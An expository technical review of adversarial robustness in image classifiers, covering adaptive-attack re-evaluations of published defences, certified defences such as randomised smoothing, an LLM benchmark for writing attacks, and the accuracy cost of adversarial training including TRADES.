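Developers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially reduced the robust accuracy of all thirteen defences they studied, which were recent work from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. The developers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

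Most of the successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. One defence combined four measures of how well a picture fitted each class, and its developers failed to break it by attacking all four at once. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four had much influence on the answer, so they attacked that one. To avoid a detector, they also made the altered picture's class scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1%. Another defence trained the network with an unusual loss, but its developers tested it with attacks that used the cross-entropy loss. Attacking the training loss instead reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

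The most striking case was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the network's output jump at countless points, where the gradient is of little use to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the picture. An attack using this estimate reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained model with the defence from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have produced a more robust model, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same for many of the other defences that developers had combined with it.

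Tramèr and colleagues chose these thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas and left out others that they expected to fail in the same way, so the results do not give a failure rate for defences in general. They accept that some of the techniques might help if used differently. Mądry was a co-author, so the testers were not all neutral about adversarial training. But the developers of twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

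### How far the published figures moved

In their AutoAttack study, Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 47.04% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, slightly above the 45.8% in the original paper. AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04%. Three years of better attacks had lowered the model's robust accuracy by about two or three percentage points, depending on the starting figure. Robust accuracy for the group's MNIST model fell from 89.62% to 88.50%.

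Two other CIFAR-10 models fell from reported figures of 31.4% and 32.32% to 0.00% and 0.28%. Defences that use randomness did little better. The strongest version of JEM, a classifier that also learns to generate pictures, fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust defences all relied on some form of adversarial training, and that several defences with better published figures than the 2017 model were much less robust than it.

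Some modified forms of adversarial training also lost a great deal. Feature scattering fell from 60.6% to 36.64%, and bilateral adversarial training fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Both remained far more robust than an ordinary network, but less robust than the plain method they were supposed to improve on. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on robustness testing, even TRADES, one of the most widely used forms, can hide gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting. The good record of training against a strong attack therefore doesn't extend to every method called adversarial training.

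The 2017 model's accuracy under attack is stable but only 44.04%, so an attacker still succeeds on more than half of all test images.

### Randomised smoothing

All of these results come from attacks, whereas certified defences offer a proof of robustness for each picture. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues proposed and Cohen and colleagues improved in 2019. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes it as a way to turn any classifier into one with provable robustness to ℓ2 changes, even on ImageNet.

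The defender makes many copies of the picture and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label is the answer. Suppose the correct class would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. An attacker who moves the original picture by an ℓ2 distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share cannot change much. In the worst case it falls to

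Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. The correct class keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true for every r smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, with σ = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 when p = 0.9, and 0.58 when p = 0.99. No future attack can overturn this result, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the change.

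The guarantee covers only small budgets because the defender has to estimate p from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.25, this guarantees a distance of about 0.95, the most possible without more copies. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, well beyond the guarantee. Increasing σ would extend the guaranteed distance, but the added noise would hide more of the picture and the classifier would make more mistakes. Certifying a picture this way also takes 100,000 passes through the network, while an adversarially trained model can classify it in one.

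Formal verification can also prove robustness, by analysing the network's calculations directly, without random noise. NIST considers it limited by the amount of computation it requires and the kinds of operation it can handle. It works best on small problems. The most robust MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested came from training designed for certification. Its developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbation budgets, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with the measured robustness of adversarial training.

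### Diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues introduced diffusion purification in 2022. It seemed to offer high robustness on harder images without retraining the classifier. A diffusion model is a network trained to generate images by removing noise step by step. The defender adds enough noise to the input to drown out the attacker's change, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and gives the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. PixelDefend used the same approach with a much weaker generative model.

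This defence is also hard to test because the cleaning process uses random noise and runs a large network many times in succession, difficulties that Athalye and colleagues had described in 2018. Talluri reports that early evaluations used faulty gradients through this process and often cleaned each adversarial example only once. A single run can make a random defence look much stronger than it is. If an adversarial example gets past the defence 30% of the time, one run will usually record the attack as a failure. But an attacker who can submit the same picture ten times, with new noise each time, has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

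In 2025 Kassis and colleagues repeated the evaluation with correct gradients and properly sampled randomness. According to Talluri, the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed, even in versions that clean the image several times and take a majority vote. Another group independently reached the same conclusion using a testing system called DiffHammer. Purification therefore no longer has the large advantage over adversarial training that it once seemed to have.

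NIST describes a certified defence that puts a diffusion model in front of a standard classifier and applies randomised smoothing to the pair. The diffusion model makes the noisy copies easier to classify, which raises p and extends the guaranteed distance. Better attacks cannot weaken this guarantee, because it does not depend on any attack failing.

### NIST's assessment

NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems and ways to reduce their harm. The March 2025 edition cites work by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues as evidence that many proposed defences fail against stronger attacks. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three main classes of defence that have proved resilient, and does not include purification used on its own.

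NIST qualifies the endorsement, finding that all three classes trade some accuracy for robustness and need extra computation during training. It considers designing a model that is both robust and accurate an open problem.

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and on ways to mitigate those attacks. The 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

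### Automating the re-evaluations

A few specialists found most of the failures above by spending a long time on each defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defences they studied. Results on k-Winners-Take-All models support this argument, because AutoAttack was much less effective against them than a tailored attack. But an AI system that can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it does not have to rely on a single strategy.

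*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI systems can do this. Carlini and colleagues collected working implementations of 51 published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on how to attack them. They gave language models the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and let them write and run programs. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published code, defeated 11 of the 51 defences. An earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defeated 18 of the 24 simplified defences but only about 13% of the published ones.

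The agents followed the same steps as a human attacker, so Carlini and colleagues could see where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and obtained a gradient through 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 of these, and PGD on 11. Many of the early failures were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. The later failures usually came from obfuscated gradients. In one case the agent replaced an awkward operation with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which was useless for finding adversarial examples.

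These results date from March 2025, and AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so they should be read as a minimum for what current systems can do. Even then, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a developer could afford to run one before publishing.

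## How much accuracy adversarial training costs

Papers on adversarial training nearly always report the clean accuracy of the robust model. They seldom report what a standard model scores on the same pictures, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy the robustness cost. The accuracy gap supplies the missing figure:

accuracy gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of a standard model.

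A negative gap means the robust model makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than the standard model. The size of the gap depends heavily on which standard model the robust model is compared with. The 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench have a mean clean accuracy of 73.1%. The best standard model scores 91.0%, a gap of −17.9 points, and the median standard model on the same public ranking scores 82.6%, a gap of −9.5 points. The mean gap is −8.5 points when the robust models are compared with standard models that have the same architectures.

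Someone choosing a model needs a comparison with the best one available. Isolating the effect of adversarial training requires comparing networks with the same architecture, because a newer or larger network would score differently under any kind of training.

### The gap in 186 robust models

In July 2026 Bunzel calculated these gaps for the 186 robust models on RobustBench. The best and median standard accuracies came from Papers with Code, a site that ranks published results. For the same-architecture comparison, Bunzel looked up each network's standard accuracy in research papers and public model libraries. These are the mean gaps in percentage points:

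| Images and budget | Best standard model | Median standard model | Same architecture | Ten most robust models, against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

A gap of a few points in accuracy can mean a large increase in errors. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the robust model has a clean accuracy of 87.5%, which is 7.6 points below the standard model's accuracy of about 95.1%. It therefore gets 12.5% of ordinary pictures wrong instead of 4.9%, about two and a half times as many.

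The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ list have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for the whole list. Clean and robust accuracy therefore tend to rise together among published models. But developers of the leading models also used larger networks and more training images, which can raise both scores, so this trend doesn't mean that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-100 models still trail the median standard model by 15.1 points in clean accuracy.

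A few robust models match or slightly beat the standard model they are compared with. On ImageNet, the best result is 0.39 points above a standard network with the same architecture. Bunzel took many of the standard ImageNet scores from an older set of trained weights, although the same library also offers weights from an improved training recipe. Some of the robust models may therefore have benefited from newer training techniques.

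The gap has narrowed over time, most clearly on ImageNet. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, 25.0 points below the best standard model of the time. By 2024 the mean was 77.4% and the gap was 13.7 points. On CIFAR-10 the gap grew from 12.4 points in 2019 to 14.9 in 2020, then fell to 6.3 in 2023 before rising to 8.1 in 2024. Bunzel also lists a gap of 6.4 points for 2018, but assumes that the best standard model then scored only 93.57%. A network from 2016 had already reached 96.0%, according to Bunzel's same-architecture comparison.

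### How reliable the figures are

Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of the matches are approximate. For example, nobody had published a standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a network often used in adversarial training, so Bunzel substituted the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the larger network would score higher after ordinary training, this substitution makes the gap look too small.

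With only exact matches, the mean gap on CIFAR-10 is −7.9 points under ℓ∞ and −4.0 under ℓ2. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrinks from −17.5 to −14.0 points, but only ten models remain. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so the gap there doesn't change.

The standard accuracies come from published sources with different training and testing methods. The CIFAR rankings contain only 20 to 22 standard models, so adding or removing one can change the median. The newest robust model dates from 2024. Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, while the tables show a mean of 87.5%.

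Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training the same network with and without adversarial training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with ResNet-18, a fairly small network. PGD training lowered its clean accuracy from 94.6% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 75.2% to 57.2% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 loss of 10.5 points is larger than Bunzel's average, which includes bigger networks and models trained on extra images. The CIFAR-100 loss of 18.0 points is close to Bunzel's 17.5.

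*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) checks the published ImageNet scores of robust models by testing RobustBench models on the same sample of 1,000 pictures. Eleven of them had clean accuracies between 69.6% and 79.1%, in line with Bunzel's mean of 73.1%. Models that give up similar amounts of clean accuracy can still differ considerably in robustness. Two of the eleven both scored 75.3% on ordinary pictures, but under AutoAttack one scored 38.8% and the other 47.0%.

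### The cost grows with the training budget

Training with a larger budget costs more clean accuracy. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate models with PGD at four ℓ∞ budgets and compared them with standard models. Their clean accuracies were:

| Training budget | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
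|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.1% | 95.4% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 69.8% | 60.2% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 93.2% | 66.1% | 58.2% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 90.9% | 61.1% | 55.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 55.6% | 51.5% |

Training a classifier to resist very small changes lowers its clean accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, training ResNet-18 at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget from 27.8% to 83.7%. Training against larger changes lowers clean accuracy more and gives less protection. When Hou and Liu increased the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255, clean accuracy fell by another 4.4 points, while accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose only from 26.8% to 31.3%. Both of these AutoAttack results are low for PGD training. Pan and Yao reached 50.49% by averaging weights and keeping the best copy of the model. Hou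 and Liu trained for 200 epochs, so robust overfitting may have lowered their results.

Training for a stronger attack than the model will face also lowers its accuracy. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 scored 74.3%, 9.3 points below the one trained at 1/255. Hou and Liu developed a single network that takes the expected attack strength as an extra input. Its clean accuracy was 93.9% when this input was set for no attack and 87.4% when it was set for 8/255, so the user still has to guess how strong the attacks will be.

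A larger perturbation budget in training also lowers clean accuracy on medical images, though by less. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, a 2026 study, robust models again lost clean accuracy, and those trained at 8/255 scored slightly lower than those trained at 4/255.

### Some classes lose much more than others

An average gap can hide much larger losses in particular classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD at 8/255, then counted the errors in each class. The table shows the two classes with the most errors after standard training and the two with the fewest:

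| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, robust | Increase | Error under PGD, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 points | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 points | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 points | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 points | 34.3% |

Cats and dogs, already the hardest to classify, lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least protection. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so class imbalance cannot be the reason.

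Standard models are already more accurate on some classes than others, and adversarial training makes their accuracy more uneven. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found this on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes negligible in standard models, but their own results include error rates of 11.3% for cats and 1.8% for cars. On CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of strong and weak classes across different architectures and training settings. They therefore attribute the pattern mainly to the images, and suggest that models do badly on cats and dogs because the two look alike.

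Adversarial training can make losses uneven across classes even when average accuracy hardly changes. Xu and colleagues showed this with a simplified problem in which errors shift from an easy class to a hard one. A single measurement is enough to illustrate their argument. Suppose that its values follow a bell curve centred on −2 with standard deviation 1 for the easy class, and one centred on 2 with standard deviation 2 for the hard class. The classifier assigns every value above a chosen cut-off to the hard class.

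The cut-off with the fewest errors, about −0.34, misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. If an attacker can move any value by up to 0.5, the worst attack moves every value 0.5 towards the other class. The best robust cut-off is therefore the one that would suit bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5, which is about −0.08. On unaltered values, it misclassifies 2.8% of the easy class and 14.9% of the hard class, and the average error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%. This mechanism can explain only part of the loss in the CIFAR-10 results, because all four classes in the table lost clean accuracy.

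More recent experiments by Zhao and colleagues show the same imbalance. PGD training reduced average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.5 points, but the worst class's accuracy fell by 22.4 points, from 86.3% to 63.9%. The researchers also tested six existing methods for making robust models fairer. The best of these on clean images raised the worst class's accuracy to 72.3%, 14 points below the standard model. After PGD training on CIFAR-100, the worst tenth of classes had a clean accuracy of 29.3% and an accuracy of 2.3% under AutoAttack.

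*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training increased the clean error rate on ImageNet by 54% relative to the standard model and widened the differences between classes. A modified version of the training reduced both effects but did not remove them.

Models with better overall robustness are still weaker on some classes than on others. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) estimated a guaranteed level of robustness for each class in 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the models, and the more robust models tended to have larger differences between their strongest and weakest classes. The difference is one score minus the other, so it would grow somewhat even if every class improved by the same proportion.

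### When a robust model makes fewer errors

Whether robustness is worth its cost depends partly on how many inputs are attacks. If a share p of inputs are attacks, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

Take a standard CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 95.1% that fails under every attack, and a robust model with a clean accuracy of 87.5% and a robust accuracy of 53.4%. These are roughly Bunzel's averages for the ℓ∞ budget. The robust model loses 7.6 points on ordinary inputs and gains 53.4 points on attacks. The two models make the same number of errors when (1 − p) × 7.6 = p × 53.4, which gives

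p = 7.6 / (7.6 + 53.4) = 12.5%.

The robust model therefore makes fewer errors only if more than about one input in eight is an attack. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, the standard model makes about 585 errors and the robust model about 1,284. The same calculation with Bunzel's averages gives a threshold of about 4% for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 15% for ImageNet and 35% for CIFAR-100, again assuming that attacks always fool the standard model.

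A better robust model lowers the threshold. The MeanSparse model for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and kept 73.1% accuracy under an adaptive attack. It would make fewer errors than even the best standard model, which has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, if more than about 7.5% of inputs were attacked.

The threshold also varies by class. With the error rates Xu and colleagues measured, it is about 6% for cars and 58% for cats. A system that mainly recognises cats would usually make fewer errors with the standard model, even if half its inputs were attacks.

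Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, derived this break-even rule from a game between an attacker and a defender. They put the threshold at about 17% for models from Mądry and colleagues. For models produced by "free" adversarial training, a mild version became worthwhile at about 10%, and a stronger version beat the mild one only above about 30%. Samsinger and colleagues argue that a rational attacker will nearly always attack, because the attacker has little to lose from failed attempts, which usually go unpunished. But the attacker may control only a small share of the inputs, perhaps 1%, and at that level a defender who simply wants the fewest errors does better with the standard model.

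That conclusion depends on an assumption they state openly: a mistake on an attack costs the defender the same as a mistake on an ordinary input. In a security system, one successful attack can do far more harm than one ordinary mistake. If an error under attack costs c times as much, the break-even share becomes

p = 7.6 / (7.6 + 53.4c).

With c = 10 the threshold falls to 1.4%, and with c = 100 it falls to 0.14%, or about one input in 700. The robust model could then be the better choice even if attacks were rare.

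Comparing error counts can also overstate the value of a robust model. A robust accuracy of 53.4% means an attack succeeds on 46.6% of pictures, and an attacker who needs only one success can try several. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success with five different pictures is 1 − 0.534⁵, or about 96%. The robust model therefore lowers this attacker's chance of success only from 100% to 96%, and it makes about two and a half times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as a standard model.

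## Whether the images themselves force the trade-off

On CIFAR-10, robust models lose 7.6 points of clean accuracy on average in Bunzel's same-architecture comparison. Better training might remove this loss, or the images themselves may cause it. If some of the details that best predict an image's class are also easy for an attacker to change, a robust model has to ignore them, and it will make more mistakes on ordinary images however well its developers train it.

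### An artificial problem where the trade-off is certain

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the data force the trade-off in a simple artificial problem. Each input is a list of numbers, called features, and belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other features are weak. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly above zero for class +1 and equally far below zero for class −1.

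Suppose there are 900 weak features, centred on 0.1 for class +1 and on −0.1 for class −1. The sign of one weak feature gives the right class 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 keeps the centre at 0.1 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√900, or 0.033. The centre is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the one strong feature.

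An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can reverse this. On an input from class +1, the attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.2, which moves their centre from 0.1 to −0.1, where it would be for class −1. The average then gives the right answer 0.1% of the time. The same budget can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% with or without an attack.

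The most accurate classifier possible uses both kinds of feature and is right about 99.95% of the time. But in a typical decision, the weak features together carry about six times as much weight as the strong one, and shifting them by 0.2 reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 0.6%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict applies to every classifier. If a classifier misclassifies a share δ of unaltered inputs, its robust accuracy at this budget is at most 19δ. The factor of 19 is 0.95/0.05, the odds that the strong feature is right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

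The proof works because an attacked input can look exactly like an ordinary input from the other class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on 1% of inputs, while the strong feature is wrong on 5%. In the best case for robustness, all the classifier's errors fall within that 5%, so it errs on a fifth of those inputs and follows the weak features on the other four fifths. The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and shifts its weak features to the wrong side. The classifier cannot distinguish the result from an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so it again follows the weak features four times in five, which now gives the wrong answer. It stays correct on a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, or 19% of all inputs. On the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong class and the classifier always errs.

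More data would not help, because the bound applies even when both distributions are known exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also show that when the weak features are slightly more informative than in this example, ordinary training of a common linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, and both accuracies are then 95%.

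The conflict would disappear if the strong feature were always right, since a classifier could then use it alone without losing accuracy. The proof also requires a budget at least twice as large as the weak features' distance from zero. Photographs may not meet these conditions, and Tsipras and colleagues claimed only that the trade-off may be inevitable for photographs. They found the same pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the answer, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation with it fell below a threshold. A classifier trained on only the most informative pixels was robust without adversarial training. Adding the less informative pixels back raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

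### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether photographs contain weak features like these. They define a feature as any rule that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation holds under the worst change the budget allows. A useful non-robust feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

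Nobody can read these features off a neural network, so Ilyas and colleagues used an attack to isolate them:

1. They trained a standard model on ordinary pictures.
2. For each training picture they picked a target class, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes, so that the target for every cat was "deer".
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the standard model assign the target class to the picture. For CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget was 0.5, too small a change for people to notice.
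4. They replaced the picture's label with the target class.
5. They trained a new model on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

To a person, nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong. A model that learned only what people see in the pictures would do no better than guessing after random relabelling, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. After shifted relabelling it would do worse than guessing, because it would call ordinary cats deer. The actual results, on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, were far better:

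| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, shifted target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The models learned to recognise real deer from pictures of cats that an attack had altered to be classified as "deer", so the attack must have added patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of deer. It may also have added faint traces of visible features. Gabriel Goh examined this leakage in the randomly labelled set and found that it added a small amount of accuracy. In the shifted set, relying on the visible content lowers accuracy, so the 43.7% from that set is more convincing evidence than the 63.3% from the randomly labelled one.

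Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started from a randomly chosen picture and changed it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained model gave almost the same output as for the picture they wanted to replace. The new picture should then contain the features that the robust model uses and few others. A network trained on such pictures without attacks had 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, up from 0.0% with the original pictures. Its clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4%. When they built the pictures from a standard model's features instead, the network had no robustness at that budget. Adversarial training gave much higher robust accuracy, 70.9%, but the experiment shows that removing information from the training data can make a model more robust and less accurate.

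*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives more direct evidence. Prach and Lampert object that "any rule that turns a picture into a number" is too general a definition to reveal much about a dataset. They described each CIFAR-10 picture as a mixture of 3,072 fixed patterns, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each one, and removed the 512 with the most variation. The remaining patterns contain only about 2% of the total variation, yet a standard network trained on them alone correctly classified about 85% of test pictures. With only the last 1,024 patterns, which contain 0.02% of the variation, it still classified 39% correctly. A small change to a picture can overwrite signals this faint, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extends the finding beyond everyday photographs.

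Some adversarial examples fool a network without using non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some, and a model trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that do exploit such features. A developer could in principle fix these bugs without losing accuracy, since the model gains nothing from them.

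*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the usefulness of non-robust features, which it judges across several ways of training a model. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarizes its conclusion as being that these features are shortcuts that help only models trained on labelled examples. That may be a good reason not to call them real properties of the objects in the pictures, but giving them up still lowers clean accuracy, because the classifiers in question learn from labelled examples. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test pictures on which non-robust features mislead standard models and robust models do better. Clean accuracy therefore reflects both gains and losses from these features, and on the usual test sets the gains are larger.

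These experiments support one part of Tsipras and colleagues' argument, that standard models gain accuracy from details an attacker can change. They do not show that the remaining, robust details carry too little information to replace them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a problem in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, although another boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Adversarial training finds the robust boundary without losing accuracy.

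### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the trade-off something a developer can adjust. They begin by splitting the robust error, the share of pictures on which an attack within the budget can produce a wrong answer:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of pictures that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to move them across. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Its natural error was therefore 12.7% and its boundary error 41.5%, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%. Most of its failures under attack were on pictures that it classified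 correctly when they were unaltered.

Lowering either the natural error or the boundary error can raise the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between −1 and +1 in intervals of length ε. A classifier that follows the pattern has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has no boundary for an attacker to cross. Its natural and robust errors are both 50%, so its robust error is half that of the accurate classifier.

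### How the TRADES loss works

A developer cannot train directly on these errors, because each picture counts as either 0 or 1 and the total has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace each error with a smooth quantity that is never smaller. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the model's answer is the sign of its score f(x). Define

φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ),

which is always positive and is at least 1 when a is zero or negative. On a misclassified picture, f(x) and the label y have opposite signs. Then f(x)y is negative and φ(f(x)y) is at least 1. The average of φ(f(x)y) over all pictures is therefore at least as large as the natural error.

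The same step works for the boundary error. A picture x adds to it if some allowed version x′ gets a different answer, which makes f(x)f(x′) zero or negative. For such a picture, the largest value of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over all allowed x′ is at least 1, whatever positive number λ is. Adding the two parts gives

robust error ≤ E [ φ(f(x)y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ].

Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper version, and show that it is the tightest bound of its kind that holds for every distribution and every classifier. For more than two classes they use the cross-entropy loss L and move λ outside it as a weight, β = 1/λ. The result is the TRADES loss:

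min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where f(x) is now the model's list of class probabilities. L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The part multiplied by β measures how far an attacker can move the model's answer from the one it gave on the original picture. It doesn't involve the correct label.

PGD training, by contrast, uses only the altered picture and the correct label. TRADES also uses a different attack, which searches for the altered picture on which the model's output differs most from its output on the original. The two outputs are identical at the original picture, so the gradient there is zero and the attack starts from a tiny random change. Zhang and colleagues then take ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 before each weight update.

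The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the developer is willing to give up. In the example with alternating intervals, a very small β leads to the classifier that follows the pattern and a very large one leads to the classifier that always answers +1. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with several weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
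|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7%.

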